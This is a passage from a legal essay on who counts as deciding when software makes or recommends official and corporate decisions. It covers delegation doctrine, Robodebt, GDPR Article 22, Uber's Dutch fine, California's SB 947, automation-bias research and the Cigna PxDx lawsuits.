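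It is much less clear that software can. In the lecture *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers not to assume that the Carltona principle extends to automated systems. The same goes for statutes that let an official delegate a power to another person, because legislators usually had people in mind when they wrote them. Lord Sales thinks this may not be a significant issue when software assists an official who actively decides. If the Home Office let the software send refusals by itself, a court would first have to ask whether the department had the power to decide applications that way.

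*Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) proposes using the principle to control machine-learning systems. A court would treat using such a system as handing over the minister's power, and would ask whether that was lawful given the seriousness of the decision, the technology's ability, and how much accountability the official kept. The judge would not have to work out how the model reached its answer, which may be impossible for systems such as Durham police's tool for predicting reoffending, which contains 4.2 million decision points.

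The proposal fits the reasoning in *Carltona*, because software that cannot judge a marriage resembles an official too junior for the work. The proposal would probably allow automatic parking permits and forbid automatic refusals of family visas. But the court would mainly examine the decision to deploy the system, and a sensible decision does not help the engineer much if nobody then opens her file.

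A stricter possibility is that officials have a duty to think that they cannot delegate, much as Pennsylvania's surgeons once had to inform patients themselves. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) takes up this idea after describing the law professor Adam Samaha's defence of some rubber-stamping. Samaha argues that when officials have too much work, rubber-stamping can produce decisions of reasonable quality without too much time or expense. His argument is persuasive for parking permits, where a mistake is easy to correct. It is less persuasive when a couple have to live on different continents while they appeal, because they bear most of the harm from the mistake themselves.

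### Keeping an open mind

Officials with discretion must not *fetter* it by applying a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to arguments for an exception.

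A related rule forbids officials from letting someone else dictate their decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

Software can easily lead an official to break both rules. Suppose the model marks couples down for living at different addresses, and the engineer rents a room in Aberdeen because she works there on weekdays. A caseworker keeps an open mind by reading her explanation and being prepared to disagree with the model. Always refusing couples it rates as high-risk would let it dictate the answer. Casale doubts that the rule against dictation would apply to an official who helped choose the model's settings or training data, because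 that official has personally considered part of the process.

Lord Sales suggests that where a statute gives someone a discretion, using an automated system that this person does not oversee may be unlawful. The Home Office might therefore have to use the software only to pick out files for closer attention. He also sees value in consistency, and the Supreme Court has sometimes held that people are entitled to have a department's internal policy applied to them. A model that treats similar couples alike would improve on two caseworkers who disagree about what a real marriage looks like, as long as someone listens to the engineer's explanation about Aberdeen.

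These rules work well when an official made the decision and the dispute is about how they made it. They are less useful when no official was involved, because they require the decision-maker to keep an open mind and no person made the decision.

### Statutes that treat a computer's output as a person's decision

Legislators can make a decision count as an official's even when no official made it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) gives the example of section 6A of Australia's social security legislation, which dates from 2001. The section lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each result as the head's own. Australia had 46 provisions of this kind in 2024, while a news article reported 29 in 2017, according to Huggins. The counts may have used different methods, but they suggest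 that the *Pintarich* majority was optimistic in predicting that such problems would be rare.

According to the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. The provision must also identify, by position, the person with ultimate responsibility. It typically provides that each automated decision "is taken to be made" by that person, usually a minister or agency head.

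This strains the doctrine because it uses a fiction to answer the question of who decided. Under *Carltona*, the minister has probably never heard of the engineer but at least a caseworker has, whereas under section 6A possibly nobody in the department has. The fiction is still useful, since a claimant knows whom to sue and the agency cannot easily argue that there was no decision because no one reached a conclusion.

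It would probably not have helped Pintarich, however, because the tax office used its software to write letters, not to decide whether to waive interest. The drafting guidance likewise requires express authority only when a system makes the decision, although it recognises that systems can also recommend decisions or summarise files for officials. An official who reads only the summary may be deciding a different case from the one the applicant presented.

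### The duty to find out

An older rule in English law requires officials to inform themselves before they decide. In 1976 the Education Secretary ordered a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. He thought the council was being unreasonable, because it had little time to select pupils for the grammar schools and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords held that his order was unlawful. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Education Secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' cooperation.

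In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this duty also covers the AI systems officials rely on. If an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. The Home Office, for example, would need to know how often its software marks genuine marriages as high risk.

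Since April 2026, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o has summarised asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). When the Home Office checked 203 summaries, 45 (about 22%) failed. Applicants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary. In the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published the month before, lawyers had already criticised the lack of an adequate assessment of how this tool and another would affect the quality of decisions. Data-protection law offers limited help, because the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

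Huq would keep the usual standard of review, which is generous to officials. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes so central that deciding without it would be irrational.

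Huq and Craig would probably agree about an official who relied on the asylum summaries without reading the transcripts, given a failure rate of 22%. They might disagree if the Home Office had tested 200 summaries and found that 4% failed, but had never checked whether errors were more common when the applicant spoke through an interpreter. A judge applying Huq's standard might accept those tests as reasonable, while a judge applying Craig's could find them inadequate for people who face torture if sent home. Craig has the better argument in cases like that, though British courts already apply "anxious scrutiny" to asylum decisions. The disagreement may therefore matter more for benefits, where judges are more deferential even though a wrong refusal can leave someone without food.

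A caseworker cannot test a language model between files, so the department will have to test it before deployment and again whenever the model changes. Lord Sales likewise wants courts to ask whether officials considered the system's accuracy in live use, not only in trials. The duty to inquire is the rule in this area that AI weakens least, because an official who never asked how well the software works is worse off in court than one who did. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the tax office won because its officer had not considered the matter.

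### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the system often divided the year's income by 26. Suppose a waiter earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, as if the waiter had hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. The government would then expect the waiter to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before.

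Automation let the government go from about 20,000 such checks a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 a Federal Court judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

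The scheme failed because an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Section 6A was in force throughout, so the law had someone to hold responsible, but the section did not let a computer decide without evidence. Government lawyers had considered whether averaging was lawful and advised in 2014 that it did not fit the legislation, but officials went ahead anyway. A clerk approving each debt would have made little difference if the clerk had to accept the averages.

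Appeals did not stop the scheme either. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, but those rulings were not public, and the government neither appealed nor changed its method. Successful claimants escaped their own debts, but the system kept sending letters to other people, so someone needed the power to examine the scheme as a whole.

### Reform in Australia and Britain

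The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, and a body to monitor and audit automated systems. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, websites would explain in plain language how the automation works, and agencies would publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Publishing the rules seems especially valuable, because any welfare lawyer could have spotted the division by 26.

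The government consulted on a framework in November 2024 but still had not produced one in 2026, when it asked the Attorney-General to lead its development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and reported in January 2026 that only four disclosed doing so.

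For now, much depends on how each new law is drafted. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns agencies that Senate committees will ask whether a computer would exercise discretion, and whether it might apply fixed criteria to decisions that should depend on the individual. Agencies must consult the Attorney-General's Department before seeking provisions for automated decisions. This guidance is sensible, but it is not law, and the government's disability insurance bill still proposed to let computers exercise discretion.

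On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create binding rules. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and a right to fast review. Chaney points to the aged-care assessment tool, whose results human assessors could not change. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but Chaney says the eventual fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor who thinks a result is probably wrong may still have to accept it.

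Groups giving evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry disagreed about how far human involvement should go, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties wanted a person involved in every government use of automation. The Law Council of Australia argued that some decisions should be reserved for humans, and that the law needs a principled way to identify them. The Law Council's approach is more practical, since a rule covering every use would require someone to approve each routine change of address. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and urged the government to act immediately.

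Most of these reforms are for people who want a human to correct a machine. Pintarich wanted the machine's letter to stand, and a power to override it would only have strengthened the tax office's position. Legislators could address his problem with a separate rule that a letter binds the agency if a reasonable recipient would read it as a decision, unless the agency sends a clear correction before the recipient relies on it. The tax office could have sent a correction at any time before Pintarich's bank lent him the money.

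## Reviewing a machine's recommendation so that the review counts

Most people who lose money or work because of a software decision want a person to review it. European data-protection law gives some of them a right to that review, against companies as well as public bodies.

Suppose a self-employed courier in Lyon works through a delivery app. The app's software compares her routes with the shortest ones, reports that she has been taking detours to increase her pay, and recommends closing her account. She took the detours because a bridge on her route was shut. If the software closes the account by itself, the decision is *solely automated*. If a manager phones her, hears about the bridge and has the power to reject the recommendation, the decision has *meaningful human involvement*. It is harder to classify the decision if a manager clicks "approve" without finding out about the bridge.

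### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars organisations from making a solely automated decision that has legal effects on someone or affects them just as seriously. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the examples of refusing a social benefit or an online credit application. Losing one's livelihood is at least as serious. The app could still rely on software alone if this was necessary for its contract with the courier, if a law authorised it, or if she explicitly consented. If it relied on the contract or her consent, it would have to let her give her side, challenge the decision and have a person intervene.

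None of these protections applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The company running the app therefore has a reason to involve a manager, and it saves most if the manager does very little. European regulators anticipated this in 2017 guidelines that require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach to drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was more than symbolic.

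A decision can also pass through several organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have used the rules on automated decisions to find out how the score was calculated, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would not have had to explain.

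The ruling works well when a decision is spread across several parties, because the court looked for the step that settled the outcome instead of the last person to handle the file. If the delivery app buys a "route honesty" score from another company and closes nearly every account that scores below 40, the scoring company has probably made the decision, even if a manager signs each closure. But the court gave no figure for how strongly a bank or an app must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. The courier would need to know how often managers keep accounts open despite a low score, and only the app has those records.

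In a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, and it may help more to say how different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put it before a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

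This kind of explanation would help the courier a lot. If she knew the app had closed her account because 31 trips were at least 2 km longer than the shortest route, she could answer with the dates of the bridge closure.

### Britain's new rules and the EU's unfinished ones

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They allow solely automated decisions with serious effects, but keep strict conditions on those that use especially sensitive data such as health records. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Under Article 22C they must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

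A British app could therefore use software to close the courier's account, and a human would deliberate only afterwards, if she asked. Many people would not ask. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could insist on a person stepping in. The British approach is reasonable for a refused discount, which a person can correct the next day with little harm done, but it is much harsher on someone who cannot pay rent while she waits for a reply.

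The EU has not amended Article 22, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would have stated that a company may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the same decision. The EU governments' first compromise draft in the Council appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The governments agreed their overall position on 21 October 2026, but the final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February.

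The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 further protects platform workers, such as couriers and drivers, by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close their accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Uber's €824,990,000 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software shut drivers out of its app. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board that coordinates Europe's data-protection regulators. Some newspapers dated them from 2020.

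Uber's systems tracked how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. The Dutch authority found that the software automatically suspended drivers with low ratings and drivers it suspected of fraud, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Stanciuc reports in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (2026) that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips drivers did not intend to complete. The French regulator, CNIL, which had received the drivers' complaint, described a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB.

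Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It said suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal, which contradicts the regulator's finding. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, adds that Uber's current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. No court has given a final judgment. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR and comes to about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4%. Uber may still get it reduced or overturned, since companies have overturned or are challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land.

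Uber's point about brief suspensions has some merit. A driver who is cheating passengers can cheat several more before a reviewer reaches the file, so a company has good reason to act within seconds. But this argument supports a short suspension followed quickly by human review. It is weak for low ratings, which rarely create an emergency.

Article 22 applies in a case like this because the regulator found that no human was involved. The case does not settle how much a reviewer must do. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", and a manager in Lyon who gave approval could say that he had looked. Under the regulator's draft guidance of March 2025, which is stricter, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

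### California's SB 947

California has a separate workplace law, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, so it would probably not cover the self-employed courier. Suppose instead that a parcel company in Fresno employs her, and that the same software recommends dismissing her over the same kind of detours.

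The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), divides such decisions by how much the employer relied on the software. The employer may not rely *solely* on it. If the employer relies *primarily* on it, a human must corroborate the decision. In that case, the employer must also tell the driver in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed the result, and whom she can contact. If she asks, the employer must describe the data about her that the system used. If the software was only a lesser factor, none of these duties applies. The statute does not define "solely" or "primarily".

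A reviewer may corroborate a recommendation with the same data that produced it. The statute lets the reviewer use work records, evaluations or interviews, but also "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system). A manager in Fresno could open the satellite record that triggered the alert, see that the van did take a longer route, and approve the dismissal. The employer may not use a recommendation that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, and this one is misleading because a closed bridge explains the longer route. But the statute does not clearly require the manager to look for that explanation.

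An earlier version of the bill would have required employers to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever they relied primarily on the software, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. A still earlier version required one even if the software only assisted the decision. Legislators also removed workers' rights to sue for damages and to obtain 12 months of their own data, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers had a fair complaint about the earliest version, because a manager who glanced at a delivery dashboard before giving a warning might have had to investigate. But legislators could have kept the duty to investigate for dismissals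 alone.

The best part of SB 947 is its rule about proof. Once a case shows that a system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no records will struggle to do either. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, advises employers to use trained reviewers and document each review, although the statute expressly requires neither. The penalty is only $500 for each violation, so skipping 100 reviews could cost $50,000, perhaps less than a reviewer's salary. A large employer would worry more about court orders and legal fees.

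### Automation bias

These laws assume that a person who reviews a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. People often defer to the mistaken machine instead, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft. Those with only ordinary gauges responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Those who also had a computer that usually alerted them, but gave no alert for these events, responded correctly to only 59%. Even very experienced radiologists showed this bias in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, rating about 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

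Experiments with newer systems have found similar effects. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Half could consult correct advice from GPT-4o, while the other half received advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases. The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9% on average and the others 73.3%. The trial was small, but it suggests that a training course may not be enough to keep reviewers from being misled by a machine's mistakes.

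Reviewers can also miss discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants. Without AI, participants picked white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases. A discriminatory pattern is especially hard to notice when reviewing one file at a time, because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself.

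The design of the task matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check labels suggested by AI. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong labels. Many offices create the same incentive by letting a reviewer approve a recommendation with one click but requiring a written paragraph to reject it.

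Nobody lost a job or a loan in these experiments, so participants may have been less careful than a manager who knows that a courier's income depends on the answer. They may also have been more careful than that manager is by the 90th file of the day. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but reviewers can miss a larger share of them, because rare mistakes are harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

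### What a reviewer needs

To review the courier's case properly, a manager needs the authority to overrule the software, the competence to judge its output, information from a source other than the software, enough time, and a record of what he did.

A reviewer has authority to reject a machine's recommendation only if he can do so without being penalized. If his bonus depends on how often he agrees with the software, his formal power to disagree is worth little. The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. The rule is sensible, and other legislatures could copy it.

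Competence includes knowing what the software measures. In this case it measures distance, which is only indirect evidence of honesty. Competence can also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall. Even so, a company that relies on reviewers should have them decide some cases without the software to maintain their skills.

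Independent information would have saved the courier's account. The satellite record, the distance calculation and the recommendation agree because the last two come from the first. Only a phone call, a road-closure notice or another courier's route could show why she took the detours. A manager could also write down his own view of the file before opening the recommendation, which would reduce its influence on him.

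California's privacy regulator has adopted a definition of human involvement that covers much of this, in rules whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is clearer than SB 947, which leaves the privacy rules in force for the businesses they cover. But the definition sets no minimum time for review, and a manager who has to close 200 files before lunch will probably not phone anyone.

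The reviewer should make the record during the review and list what they consulted beyond the recommendation. "Reviewed and agreed" is almost no evidence that the manager reviewed the case. "Called the courier at 10.40; she says the bridge was closed; the city's website confirms it" is better evidence, because it would be hard to write without either reviewing the case or lying.

### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

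Critics argue that a required human reviewer often protects the organisation more than the person affected. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, called such a human a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. The policies may therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. On this view, officials should prove that a system works before using it, rather than rely on a reviewer to catch its mistakes.

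The criticism is partly wrong about who is held responsible. Data-protection law puts the duty on the organisation, and the Dutch authority fined Uber rather than an employee. The risk of being blamed is greater for professionals who are personally responsible for what they sign, such as the doctors whom some American states require to make insurance coverage decisions. The criticism about reviewers' competence is much stronger, and an organisation can answer it only by measuring what its reviewers do.

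Override rates are the easiest thing to measure. If the app's managers reject none of 1,000 recommendations to close accounts, either the software is almost perfect or the managers are not reviewing its recommendations. A second person can find out which by deciding a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. Without such a sample, a higher override rate is also hard to interpret. Managers who reject 4% of recommendations might be catching most of the software's mistakes, or they might be rejecting good recommendations at random to look independent, which a target for overrides would encourage.

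*Seeded errors* test attention more directly. The app could put 20 files with known mistakes among the 1,000 and make sure that none of them led to a closure. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real luggage. If the managers catch 14 of the 20, their measured catch rate is 70%, but with so few test files their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Planted mistakes may also be more obvious than real ones. If every planted file contains an impossible distance, the managers could catch them all and still never learn about a closed bridge. Planting mistakes regularly may also help keep reviewers alert, because it makes errors less rare.

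Unlike the other two measures, a *cap on caseload* guarantees time. If a manager may review at most 24 files in an eight-hour day, the manager has 20 minutes for each file. The cap cannot prove that the manager used that time, but it makes it harder to blame an overloaded employee for a mistake. If the company breaks the cap, the company is plainly responsible.

Measurement may also show that review does harm. Suppose managers catch 70% of the software's wrong recommendations but also overrule 2% of its correct ones. Whether review helps or harms across 1,000 recommended closures then depends on how often the software is wrong.

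| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong closures that remain after review | 15 | 3 |
| Correct closures that managers overrule | 19 | 20 |
| Total mistakes after review | 34 | 23 |

Review reduces the number of mistakes from 50 to 34 with the weaker software but raises it from 10 to 23 with the better software. The mistakes are not equally bad, which a company could overlook if it used figures like these to argue for removing the managers. Wrongly closing an account takes away someone's income, while wrongly keeping one open leaves a dishonest courier on the app until the next alert. Even with the better software, review saves seven honest couriers but keeps 20 dishonest ones a little longer. Many people would accept that, though they might not if the software were used to find drivers who endanger passengers.

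The figures also depend on someone knowing which recommendations were wrong. Testing the software on past data would not reveal the error in the courier's case, because the data would record a detour and a closed account, which the test would count as a success. She is the person most likely to know about the bridge, so the most useful reviewer is one who has to hear from her. But Article 22 and its British successors give her a special right to be heard only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Legislators would do better to give her that right whenever software recommends a decision this serious. A manager who had to read her answer before closing the account would learn about the bridge, even if he was inclined to trust the machine.

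## Proving afterwards whether anyone considered the case: the health insurance lawsuits

A duty to review a case properly is of limited use to someone who cannot prove that the review never happened. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and insurers' policies often promise the same. A patient whose claim is rejected receives a letter with a doctor's signature but has no way of knowing what the doctor did before signing it.

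Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test in autumn 2021 because his physician suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. According to ProPublica, which examined internal Cigna records with The Capitol Forum, she denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

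Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. He won by showing that he had needed the test, so he never had to prove how Cigna had reached its decision. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a refusal of this kind.

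### How PxDx works

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's office sends a bill with one code for the test and another for the patient's condition. Software checks whether the condition is on Cigna's list for that test. If it is, Cigna pays automatically, and if it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed refusals in batches without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The records showed that directors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

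Cigna (2023) called the media's portrayal of PxDx inaccurate and described the process as a way to pay doctors faster. Cigna says on its website that it uses PxDx for only about 50 cheap tests and procedures, after the patient has had them. It says it pays 94% of these claims automatically and its medical directors review the rest. Becker's Payer's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that, according to the company, a physician reviews each of these remaining claims individually, though up to 50 may arrive together.

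If the 94% figure held during those two months, the 300,000 refusals came from about 5 million claims, and PxDx approved the other 4.7 million. The dispute is about the 6% it refused, because no patient has reason to complain that software approved a claim without a doctor's help.

Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It seems right about artificial intelligence, since the software only compares codes with a list, but most programmers would call that a simple algorithm. The legal problem is the same either way, because a list can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a language model can.

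### What "by a Medical Director" means

In July 2023 patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which Clarkson Law Firm filed for six of them, alleges that Cigna's policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director" and that the PxDx system made them instead. Cigna answered that its medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using it.

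Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that answer in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that, even assuming Cigna had wide discretion to interpret its policies, it could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicts with the policy's plain language. California law also allows only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even supervise the software.

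The ruling concerns what a promise and a statute mean. At that stage, a judge assumes most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. No court has found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that allegation but admitted that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

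All six patients lost their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three could continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits. Two of those three could also continue under California's law against unfair business practices.

Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, was not among them. Cigna had refused to pay $198 for an ultrasound that her doctor ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient, and that Cigna had sent no such letter to Kisting-Leung or two of the other plaintiffs. The three suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this, so Drozd found that PxDx had not been involved in their cases.

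Randall Rentsch had the opposite problem. He alleged that a 2016 letter had mentioned PxDx, and Drozd held that the letter should have prompted Rentsch to sue sooner. Rentsch lost two of his three claims as a result. Cigna has since denied sending the letter. A patient therefore needs a document to prove that the insurer used the system, but the same document can start the limitations period years before the patient understands what it means.

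Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh are now the named plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked the court to set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Arguments on certification would run until March 2027. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

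### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. At that rate, the doctor who refused 60,000 claims in a month would have needed 20 hours. At five minutes each, she would have needed 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 31 full-time doctors.

If the figures are accurate, they are strong evidence about the group as a whole. In the 100 hours, Cigna's doctors could have completed at most 1,200 five-minute reviews, or 0.4% of the total, so almost none of these patients can have had a review that long.

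The average is weaker evidence about any one patient. If the doctors had read 1,000 files for five minutes each and signed the other 299,000 refusals in bulk at 0.2 seconds each, the speed the former Cigna doctor described, the overall average would still be 1.2 seconds. Cigna could argue that a particular patient's file might be one of the 1,000 that were read. That is unlikely, and a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. But courts have often been reluctant to decide an individual case on statistics alone. The patient must also prove that she belongs to the group at all, which Kisting-Leung could not do.

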